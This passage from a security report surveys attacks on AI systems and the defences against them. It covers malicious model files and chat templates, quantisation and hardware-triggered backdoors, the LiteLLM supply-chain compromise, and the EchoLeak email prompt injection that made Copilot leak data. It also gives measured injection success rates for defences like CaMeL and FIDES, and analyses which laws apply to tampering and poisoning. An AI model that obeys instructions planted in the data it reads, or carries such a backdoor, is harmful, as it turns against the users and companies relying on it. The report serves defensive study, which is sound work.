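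Against the Hugging Face attacks this safeguard is irrelevant. Mir2k and timdedid published from their own accounts and had nothing to steal.

### Safe file formats

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code as soon as a program opens the file. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* found pickle files on Hugging Face that downloaded remote-control malware. The GGUF and Safetensors formats were designed to store weights as plain data, so opening these files does not run code this way.

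Düzgün's findings show the limits of that protection. Software that loads Safetensors files rejects any file with extra bytes, which would have blocked Mir2k's hidden program, while software for GGUF ignores them. But Safetensors models have chat templates too, usually in a separate file, so timdedid's attack would work with either format. The software that runs GGUF models usually keeps the template from reaching the rest of the computer, but the template can still add text that persuades a user or an agent to run something.

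No file format can guarantee that a model's weights are harmless. *Mind the Gap*, by Egashira, Staab and colleagues, describes an attack on quantisation, the rounding of weights to fewer digits so that a model fits on a smaller computer. Malicious behaviour that is absent from the full model can appear after rounding, so a vendor that tests the full model but installs the compressed one can miss it.

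The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports a laboratory demonstration by the security company CertiK. Given the same weights and prompt, an agent opened the Calculator on an Apple Mac but produced a polite greeting on an NVIDIA server. CertiK had trained the model to respond to a difference in how the two machines treat extremely small numbers.

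### Scanning

Automated scanners look for known malware or suspicious patterns. Someone outside the company reported the malicious LiteLLM release 27 minutes after it appeared, but the company's staff did not learn of the attack for nearly another hour. The attack happened before six in the morning in California. Faster contact between researchers and maintainers could have cut the release's time on PyPI by perhaps half.

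The Hugging Face files were harder to detect. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert, according to ThreatRoundup. One hidden program was followed by half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would miss it. The other was compressed, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise. Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many language models are larger.

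Düzgün has released a scanner that reads templates and looks for surplus data without running the model. It can also rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Such tools improve after each attack. In February 2025, researchers found two deliberately broken malicious pickle files, and the developers of a popular scanner updated it to read broken files, according to CNCF's *nullifAI*. Attackers can test their next files against the same free tools before uploading them.

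A scanner also needs access to what it scans, so it can become a target. After March, LiteLLM adopted the safer arrangement of running the scanner in an isolated environment that holds no publishing credentials.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists every component of a system with its version and supplier. For an AI system, the list should also include the model files with their hashes, the chat templates, and the fine-tuning datasets. Operators cannot use the list to detect a malicious component, but once someone else has identified one, they can check much faster whether their system contains it.

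After the October attack, Neely asked whether companies could list the systems that used LiteLLM and the keys they would need to change. Many probably could not, because other packages install LiteLLM as a dependency. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 packages in their reference set, too many for anyone to track from memory. An ordinary bill of materials can show which systems used LiteLLM, but to know which keys to change, the company also needs a record of which credentials each system could read.

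If the same list also covered training data, a vendor could use it to find which of its models had trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned. But the list is only as reliable as the information suppliers provide.

### Updating quickly or waiting

Waiting even one day before installing a new version would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, but the delay has to restart with every version. A customer who waited three days after Mir2k's upload of 22 November and then accepted later changes automatically would have received the malicious template on 26 November.

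Delaying updates also relies on other people installing them sooner. The March malware was discovered because a developer installed it on the day it appeared. If everyone waited a week, only researchers would examine new releases during that week, and they might miss malware that stays inactive until later.

The larger cost is that updates repair security flaws. A simple comparison helps to separate the cases. Waiting one day is worthwhile if

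p × d > f

where p is the probability that the new release is malicious, d is the probability that somebody exposes it within that day if it is, and f is the probability that attackers exploit a flaw in the old version during the day. This treats both kinds of attack as equally harmful. Suppose that one release in 1,000 is malicious and that researchers expose nine in ten of these within a day. Waiting then removes a risk of 0.09%. If the release only adds features, f is close to zero and the customer should wait. If it closes a flaw through which attackers enter 1% of unrepaired gateways a day, waiting adds about 11 times as much risk as it removes.

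AI has probably raised f. When LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry (a restricted download site) in October, it explained that anyone can now ask a model to compare a new release with the old one and identify the flaw that the new one fixes. The company assumes that attacks, which used to follow its security warnings, now begin when it publishes a release. An attacker can also exploit the urgency to update by presenting a malicious release as an emergency fix.

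LiteLLM now gives some customers fixes for the most serious flaws before everyone else, through a private registry that it says is permanent (LiteLLM, 2026). On 6 October it finished fixing a flaw that could let an outsider take control of gateways with an enterprise licence. It offered the fixed versions privately to customers with that licence and published them on 27 October. This gave customers time to update before attackers could study the fix, but notifying them all took a week longer than planned, and engineers had to build every release twice.

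LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in the week of the attack because it was rushing to repair old versions, and this made its own releases less safe. After the attack, The Hacker News passed on advice to pin version 1.106.2, which was free of the malware. But the public fix for the enterprise flaw came only with 1.106.5, six days later, so enterprise customers who followed the advice presumably went back to a version that an outsider could take over.

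Companies can make the choice less risky by installing a small fix for the version they already use instead of a new release, since there is less new code to check. They may have legal duties to fix flaws and report attacks, which limit how long they can wait.

A company can reduce the harm from a malicious release even after installing it. A gateway needs to contact only a handful of model providers and internal systems, so a firewall could block every other address. In both LiteLLM attacks, this would probably have stopped the malware from sending stolen keys to its lookalike website. The same rule would be much harder to apply to a developer's laptop, which needs to reach most of the web and often holds as many credentials.

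## EchoLeak: hidden instructions in the data an assistant reads

An attacker can turn an AI assistant against its user with ordinary prose, because the assistant may follow instructions in the emails, documents and web pages it reads. The victim doesn't have to install malicious code, as the victims of the LiteLLM hijacking did. In January 2025 researchers at the security startup Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, leak a company's confidential data. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft has fixed it, but all assistants built on language models share the underlying weakness.

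### How one email could steer Copilot

Copilot answers an employee's questions using whatever that employee can open, including mail and shared files. A search program picks passages that look relevant and adds them to the model's input with the question. An outsider can't question Copilot or open the files, but can email the employee, and the search program may then add text from that email to the model's input.

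The researchers' email looked like normal business correspondence and carried no malware. Once the search program had retrieved it to help answer a question, the model treated some of its sentences as instructions. The model copied confidential details from the rest of its input into its answer, in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker when it displayed the answer. Specialists call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the victim does have to ask Copilot something, which most people with a Copilot licence will do sooner or later.

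Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind. A classifier screened incoming text for hidden instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a rule limited which websites the application could contact. The researchers found a gap in each. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that they had spent about three months working out how Copilot was built.

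### Severity, repair and known use

The public catalogue of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. In the entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated it 7.5 (high). Both considered the attack easy and the possible loss of confidentiality high. Unlike the institute, Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity and found that the flaw exposed components beyond the flawed one. Microsoft's assessment fits the definition of interference better, since the email changed what Copilot did.

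The repair took five months. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, told Goldman that this was unusually long, partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft tried a first fix in April and discovered further problems in May. It completed the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The researchers published their findings on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and images from outside email before the model reads it. Microsoft also reportedly let customers keep outside email out of Copilot's input in certain contexts. This is a more thorough remedy, but it prevents Copilot from using what clients and suppliers have written.

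Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded "Exploitation: none" on 14 June 2025. A victim would probably not have noticed an attack, because the attacker's email could make Copilot conceal where its instructions came from. Microsoft was in a better position to check for attacks because it ran the service.

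Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use. But the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of data-stealing attacks that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products.

### One stream of text

A chat template joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved emails into one stream of text. Developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, but nothing in the model enforces this learned behavior.

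The habit is hard to learn perfectly because ordinary emails are full of requests. If a colleague writes "please send the figures by Friday", the assistant should mention the request in a summary without sending anything. If the user then says "deal with this email", sending the figures may be right. The assistant has to interpret a sentence to decide whether it is an order, and an attacker can write text that it will misinterpret.

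### The comparison with SQL injection

Many programmers liken prompt injection to SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A vulnerable website builds its commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor can type SQL and make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command.

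In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the centre's technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that the comparison leads developers to expect an equally complete remedy. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model handles both as tokens, so training it to prefer instructions, or marking outside text as data, imposes a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

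David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he advises them to assume that a language model will sometimes be deceived and to limit the consequences. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

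He also bases his warning on the history of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, after developers had put databases behind many websites without protecting them. It took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made the attacks rare. He fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their software.

### Training and filters

Some defences are meant to make the model less likely to be deceived. Developers train it on examples of injected instructions so that it learns to ignore them, and they use separate classifiers to check what an agent reads. Lists of forbidden phrases are of little use because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

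Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* measures how well such defences protect an agent that operates a web browser. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and adapted them as it went. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | With earlier safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
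| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards cut the rate by a factor of five to seven for every model, a larger gain than switching from the weakest model to the strongest. The earlier safeguards had barely helped. Anthropic still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

An attacker who fails can usually try again, since emails cost almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

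P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a harder test by the security company Gray Swan. These results can be compared with this formula.

| Attempts | Measured success against Opus 4.5 | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some situations are much harder to exploit than others, and repeating an attack in those situations achieves little. Even so, the rate over a hundred emails becomes alarming even if the rate for one looks tolerable.

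The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. In February 2026 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack worked even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. A vendor that picks a model for its security results in coding could therefore badly misjudge how well it will resist attacks when it operates a hospital's desktop computers.

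### Separating commands from data

Other defences assume that the model will be deceived and restrict the consequences. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, rebuilds outside the model the boundary that the model lacks. Suppose a hospital clerk asks an assistant to book the follow-up appointment mentioned in a referral letter:

1. A first model sees only the clerk's request and writes a short program, which finds the date in the letter and then books that date.
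2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and can't be persuaded of anything, runs the program.
3. A second model reads the letter and returns the date. It has no tools of its own.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks before every action whether the rules allow that data to be used in that way.

If the letter also contains an instruction to email the patient's records to a stranger, only the second model reads that instruction, and it can't send email. The program has no step for sending the records to a stranger, and the letter can't add one. The letter can still give a false date, because the design prevents it from changing which actions the assistant takes but doesn't check whether its contents are true.

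Microsoft's own researchers published a related design in May 2025, the month of the EchoLeak fix. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, which labels data by how far it can be trusted and how confidential it is. In systems of this type, a text made from several sources takes the lowest trust and the highest confidentiality among them:

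trust(result) = min(trust of the sources)
confidentiality(result) = max(confidentiality of the sources)

An answer based on a stranger's email and an internal file would count as both untrusted and confidential. A rule against software sending such an answer outside the company would have stopped EchoLeak however the email was worded, provided the rule also covered what the software sends while displaying an answer. However, one untrusted email can cause everything the agent does afterwards to be treated as untrusted. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding selected information from the model that plans the actions, and Costa and colleagues found that this let an agent securely complete a wider range of tasks.

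*CapLite* (November 2026) compares CaMeL with four other designs on 15 small language models. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, or 0.14%. The CaMeL entry for completed tasks below is calculated from the study's efficiency figures.

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | about 27% | 93,700 |
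| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |

The safest designs completed the fewest tasks. CaMeL completed about a third fewer than Progent and used more than three times as many tokens as an agent with no defence (28,000), making it slower and more expensive to run. CapLite looks best overall, but the researchers designed it themselves. Larger models would complete more tasks with any of these designs, so the designs' ranking matters more than the percentages.

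A second independent test is less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026), published in October, adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that type commands into a computer, and tried them on 200 combinations of attack and task. Neither measurably improved security. Progent, the most useful design in the other comparison, cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The only added defence that clearly helped was a version of Meta's Llama models trained to resist injected instructions. *INFUSE* tested a simplified gate on certain commands, not CaMeL itself, so the result does not refute the original design, but it suggests that a company can't get the same protection by adding part of that design to an existing agent.

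Separation works poorly when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. If a clerk says "do whatever this letter asks", a planner that never sees the letter can't work out what to do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, finds that most can't support such tasks. The triage assistant has a similar problem, because its rating is supposed to depend on the letter. CaMeL could stop a malicious letter from causing records to be sent away, but not from making an urgent case sound routine. The vendor could add a rule that a letter may raise a patient's urgency but never lower it, although some patients would then jump the queue.

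### Permissions and confirmation

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. David C recommends a simple version for assistants, from an online discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing somebody's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't open a company's files, so Copilot couldn't open them either while reading a stranger's email. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also prevent Copilot from comparing a supplier's offer with an internal budget, which is the kind of work companies buy it for.

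A rule based on Willison's "lethal trifecta" is slightly less restrictive. An assistant is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads material from outsiders and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. The hospital's assistant needs the first two, so its vendor should block outgoing connections, as the firewall would have done to limit the LiteLLM malware. Blocking them doesn't stop an attacker from changing a rating or deleting a file.

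An assistant can also ask the user before it takes a risky step. Some of the designs in the survey rely on people to approve data transfers between separated parts of the system, but the survey leaves open how far users are willing and able to do so. Confirmation suits rare, visible actions such as a payment. It would have helped little against EchoLeak unless Microsoft had made the assistant ask before displaying every answer.

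Users may also see nothing suspicious. Gray Swan ran a public competition, designed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, in which attackers tried to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that at least some attempts succeeded against every model.

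### Whether the problem is shrinking

Attacks on some models now succeed much less often. On a Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's own browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, though by the usual statistical rule of thumb this is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the newer model did about as well or better on every prompt injection test. In the same group of agent tests, however, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model.

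The improvement has not been steady. Anthropic found that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than its predecessor. VentureBeat reported that 31.5% of attempts to hijack the Opus 4.8 browser agent succeeded without safeguards, compared with 0.5% with them. A company that connects the model to its own software without equivalent safeguards should not expect the lower figure.

Other developers' models seem to be more vulnerable. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, a blog post and so a weaker source, cites attack success rates of 60.8% for Grok 4.5, 60.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna from the Gray Swan chart on which Opus 5 scored 2.0%. OpenAI's own tests found much lower rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average success rate for indirect attacks of 2.94% on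 Luna and 3.77% on GPT-5.6 Sol in August. Much of the gap may come from whether success is counted per attempt or over several attempts. If 15 independent attempts each had a 2.94% chance, at least one would succeed 36% of the time.

Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instruction. Instructions hidden in documents and web pages worked about 75 times as often. Hidden instructions are the main concern for a hospital with honest staff, because it still receives documents from many outside senders.

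OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, a view the National Cyber Security Centre shares. New flaws also keep appearing in products that have already been patched. In June 2026 researchers disclosed SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could expose emails, files and one-time login codes. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) explains that the victim had to click a link, but the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters for suspicious links might well have let it through.

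## When tampering with an AI system is a crime

The EU, the UK and the US federal government have no separate offence of tampering with an AI system, so prosecutors have to use general laws against computer crime. These laws fit a stolen password or a malicious program well, but not a poisoned comment on a public web page, because the AI developer fetches the comment and the person who posted it never enters the developer's computers.

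### The main offences

The international model is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), or Budapest Convention. About 80 states have joined it, including the US and the UK, and each must make certain acts crimes under its own law. The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU* builds on the convention and sets penalty levels for every member state except Denmark. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code. The main UK law is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which covers interference in section 3.

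| Law | Act | State of mind | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 4 (data interference) | Damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data without right | Intent | Each state decides |
| Budapest Convention, Article 5 (system interference) | Seriously hindering a computer system without right by entering or changing data | Intent to hinder seriously | Each state decides |
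| EU directive, Articles 4 and 5 | Much the same, including making data inaccessible | Intent | At least 2 years, and at least 3 or 5 in graver cases |
| CFAA, intentional damage | Sending a program, information, code or command that causes damage without authorisation | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | 1 year, 10 with a listed harm, up to life for causing death |
| UK, section 3 | Any unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowing the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about impairing a computer, program or data | 10 years |

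The EU figures are the lowest maximum sentences a country may set. The maximum must be at least two years, though judges may impose less. It rises to at least three years when an attacker uses a purpose-built tool against a significant number of systems, and to at least five years for offences that involve criminal organisations, serious damage or attacks on critical infrastructure. Countries may leave minor cases unpunished.

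In the US, the ten-year maximum applies to a first offence if, for example, the attack costs its victims at least $5,000 in a year, damages ten or more computers, or could impair somebody's medical care. Someone who tampered with the hospital's triage assistant could therefore face ten years in prison even if a nurse caught every wrong rating in time. The UK has a more serious offence, section 3ZA, for unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life in the worst cases.

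AI systems clearly fall within these laws. The convention's definition of computer data includes programs and any information in a form that a computer can process, so it covers a model's weights. Lawyers can still dispute whether a particular way of influencing a model counts as one of the listed acts.

The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime will not settle that dispute, because its interference offences closely follow the Budapest wording. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it, and a signature alone does not count. Its main effect is to require more countries to help each other collect electronic evidence.

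### "Without right", intent and damage

All of these offences require that the attacker lacked permission. The EU directive defines "without right" as conduct that the system's owner or another right holder has not authorised, or that national law does not permit. So the same malicious prompt can be lawful from a tester the hospital hired and criminal from a stranger. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the Budapest Convention adds that common commercial practices also count as conduct "with right". This could matter a lot for AI, since companies routinely publish text to influence search engines and, more recently, chatbots.

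The convention leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to each country, but accidents fall outside it everywhere. Some laws also punish recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. The CFAA punishes reckless damage only if the offender also accessed the computer without authorisation, whereas section 3 of the UK act does not require access. For example, a website owner might run a tarpit to slow down a crawler, knowing that some of the nonsense it serves may end up in a model. In the UK, recklessness could be enough to convict the owner, provided that serving pages from one's own website counts as an unauthorised act. Elsewhere, a prosecutor would struggle to show that the owner meant to damage the model.

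The laws differ most in how they treat damage. The U.S. Code defines it broadly, as anything that leaves data or software less intact or less available. The explanatory report is narrower. It describes altering data as modifying existing data, and it considers hindering serious when it significantly reduces the owner's ability to use the system.

An intruder who relabels the hospital's triage records has clearly altered existing data. Someone who plants a backdoor through a public web page has not touched the developer's files, because the developer copied the text and ran the program that set the weights. A prosecutor could reply that the attacker used the developer as an unwitting instrument. Article 5 poses a second difficulty, because a well-made backdoor leaves the model working normally until the trigger appears, which is hard to call serious hindering. The American definition fits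 better, since a hidden command takes away some of the model's integrity even before anyone uses it.

### Legal scholarship and *Van Buren*

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest attempt to apply the CFAA to machine learning. It covers eight kinds of attack, mostly by a legitimate user of a paid service who has agreed to its terms. The table gives the paper's conclusions for the five that involve interference.

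| Attack | Illegal access, narrow reading | Illegal access, broad reading | Intentional damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Making a model do a task its maker did not intend | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model before the victim downloads it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting a flaw in the surrounding software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two middle columns reflect a split among US appeal courts over the CFAA, which forbids users from "exceed[ing] authorized access". Four courts held that a person could do this by using a computer for an improper purpose, such as one that the terms of service prohibit. Three held that the person had to obtain information that was off limits to them whatever their purpose.

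The Supreme Court chose the narrower reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), by six votes to three. A police officer in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department's rules forbade using it for private purposes. Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted this result. But the Court expressly left open whether a contract or policy can close off part of a computer, or only a technical barrier can, so terms of service may still matter in some cases.

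*Van Buren* protects people who question a model in ways its provider dislikes, for instance to find out what it was trained on. It gives poisoners much less protection, because the intentional-damage offence does not depend on access and applies to insiders and outsiders alike. The CFAA also has two lesser damage offences, one for reckless damage and one for damage of any kind, but both require access without authorisation. An attacker with a valid account is therefore likely to face either the intentional-damage charge, which requires the prosecutor to prove intent, or no damage charge at all.

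Some of the same researchers had taken a different view of evasion two years earlier. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) suggested that the CFAA might cover a doctored cheque that a bank's software misreads as worth more, treating the image as "code" and the bank's lost money as the damage. The 2020 analysis fits the statute better, because the CFAA defines money spent or lost because of an offence as "loss" and reserves "damage" for impaired data and systems, and the cheque doesn't impair the bank's software.

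The cheque forger would still almost certainly face prosecution. Article 8 of the Budapest Convention covers computer-related fraud, meaning the dishonest entry of data that causes someone to lose property. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to mislead a self-driving car would fall under ordinary laws on road safety and vandalism.

That overlap is one reason a group of specialists advised against a new offence. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that research centres at Georgetown and Stanford held in July 2022. Participants from industry, universities and government noted that many attacks on AI may not require unauthorised access, on which much of the CFAA depends. They still recommended leaving the anti-hacking laws alone, because malicious attacks were probably already illegal under other laws and a ban on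 "AI hacking" would be hard to draft without catching harmless behaviour, such as wearing sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera.

The participants also thought it too early for comprehensive legislation on who is liable for vulnerabilities in AI systems, which is a separate matter from punishing attackers. They met four months before ChatGPT came out, when few assistants could read a person's mail or run commands. Their worry about overbroad laws still seems right, but their advice to let the courts resolve the rest depends on suitable cases reaching them.

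### Malicious packages and hidden instructions

The attack on LiteLLM in October 2026 is the easiest case in this report to classify, with little left to dispute except the attacker's identity. The attacker used stolen tokens to enter the company's accounts, changed its release pipeline, deleted records and put a credential stealer on customers' computers. Entering the accounts was illegal access. The other acts were data interference, which according to the Council of Europe includes introducing viruses and other malicious code. Customers had agreed to install LiteLLM, but not the malware inside it.

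The malicious models on Hugging Face are a little harder to prosecute, because the publishers used their own accounts and broke into nothing. Mir2k's hidden program could do harm only if a user ran the command that the model suggested. If nobody did, the offence was not completed, but a prosecutor could still consider two others. One is attempt, and the other, found in the convention and the EU directive, is distributing a program designed mainly for computer crime with the intent that somebody use it that way. With timdedid's models, even the distribution offence would be hard to prove, since nobody has recovered the script that agents were told to download.

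Sending an email with hidden instructions, like the one in EchoLeak, is less clearly a crime. According to the explanatory report, sending an email to a computer is not "access". A prosecutor would have to argue that the access came later, when the assistant opened confidential files and passed them to the attacker. In the EU, the attacker must also have infringed a security measure. The EchoLeak email got past a classifier and a link filter, which should satisfy this requirement.

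It is less clear whether EchoLeak counts as interference, because it copied data without altering any, and Copilot went on working for its users. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote before prompt injection became a common concern, and the two closest rows of their table give opposite answers. The email causes no damage if it is treated as a misleading input, as in evasion, but it does if it is treated as a set of commands that makes the system do something its maker never intended. The second comparison seems closer, because the email changes what the assistant does as well as how it classifies something. An email that makes an agent delete files is much more clearly interference, because it destroys data.

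Sending an email can be unauthorised, even though anyone with an email address implicitly consents to messages from strangers. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails, the English High Court held that a computer's owner does not consent to emails meant to disrupt the system. In the US, an appeal court accepted in *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011) that a flood of emails can cause damage under the CFAA. Both cases involved enormous numbers of messages, so a court would have to extend their reasoning to cover a single, politely worded email meant to make the recipient's AI assistant act against them.

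### Teaching Tay to insult people

In their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues treat Tay as a textbook case of poisoning and conclude that poisoning is, on its face, intentional damage. The 2018 paper is more tentative. Microsoft had invited the public to talk to Tay so that it would learn from them, and the researchers ask when an innocuous message becomes malicious and when such a system is "damaged".

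The evidence suggests that users dictated most of Tay's insults with the "repeat after me" command, although both papers assume that Tay learned them. If users dictated the insults, they altered neither Tay's data nor its program, and the command worked as Microsoft had designed it. The users may well have intended to embarrass Microsoft, but embarrassing a company does not impair the integrity or availability of its system. Tay became unavailable after 16 hours only because Microsoft switched it off.

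Users clearly had permission to send messages, but whether that permission extended to abuse is disputable, and so is the damage. European prosecutors could also drop the matter as a minor case. The fraudster with 15 accounts who trains a spam filter to deliver fake invoices would be a better candidate for prosecution, because the votes are false, the filter gets worse, and the motive is money.

### Poisoned comments, expired domains and Nightshade

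Someone who posts a poisoned comment uses a website form that is open to everyone. Terms of service often forbid spam, but the preamble to the EU directive rules out criminal liability for access that is unauthorised only because it breaks such terms. The comment usually does not seriously interfere with the website either, and the drafters of the Budapest Convention wanted to punish bulk messages only when they intentionally and seriously hinder communication.

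The target is the developer who will train a model on the comment, perhaps a year later. Intent may be easier to prove than damage. One false comment looks like an opinion, but nobody has an innocent reason to post the same odd trigger phrase under 186,000 articles. Whether the text causes damage depends on its content. Text that installs a backdoor impairs the model's integrity, which counts as damage at least under the American definition. Text that makes a model slightly prefer Boeing to Airbus is much harder to distinguish from advertising, and criminalizing it would threaten a great deal of ordinary persuasion.

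Buying an expired domain is legal. The convention's drafters considered making it an offence to register other people's names as domains in order to sell them back, but left this out as a trademark matter. The new owner may put any lawful picture on the site, and doing so involves no unauthorised access to or alteration of somebody else's data. Any crime would occur when the owner serves altered pictures in order to corrupt a model. The owner would then be "inputting" data in the convention's terms, or causing the "transmission" of information in the CFAA's. The defence would answer that the developer's program requested the picture. Buying the domain with that plan is probably only preparation, which is usually too early for a charge of attempt.

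Nightshade raises the same issue, though a defendant would probably attract more sympathy. Researchers at the University of Chicago released the free tool in January 2024. It makes small changes to an artist's pictures that people barely notice, but an image generator that trains on enough of these pictures learns false associations and may draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a single concept. They say they want to make training on unlicensed art expensive enough that companies prefer to license it.

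Artists have every right to alter their own work and publish the result, so the "without right" element strongly favours them. But Nightshade is designed to damage models, and its users know this. A prosecutor could argue that the developer never authorised the damage, whoever owned the picture. The artist could respond that the developer chose to copy the picture, and an artist who has publicly refused permission for AI training can argue that the harm reaches only those who ignored the refusal. The case would be quite different if an artist secretly treated pictures with Nightshade before selling them to a company for training, because the artist would have invited the company to rely on them.

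The people behind Poison Fountain have a weaker legal position than the artists. They too serve text from websites with the owners' consent, but they have said they want to damage AI systems. That statement would give a prosecutor evidence of intent, which is normally the hardest evidence to find, but it would not show that any model had been damaged.

Distributing the tool Nightshade could be an offence only if its main purpose were a crime. If artists may lawfully use it to protect their pictures, distributing it is not an offence.

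### Cases that have reached a court

In the best-known legal dispute over sabotaged AI training, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sued a former intern in a Beijing court in November 2024 for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). It accused him of tampering with code to disrupt his colleagues' model training. ByteDance had dismissed him that August. It rejected online rumours that the sabotage had affected thousands of chips and cost tens of millions of dollars.

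ByteDance's claim was a civil one for damages, so even a judgment in its favour would not be a criminal conviction. China's Criminal Law punishes interference with computer systems with up to five years in prison, or longer if the consequences are especially serious. On the company's account, the legal elements are not very controversial, because the intern had permission to use the computers but not to spoil other people's work on them. Under US law, his valid access would rule out the two lesser damage offences and leave intentional damage.

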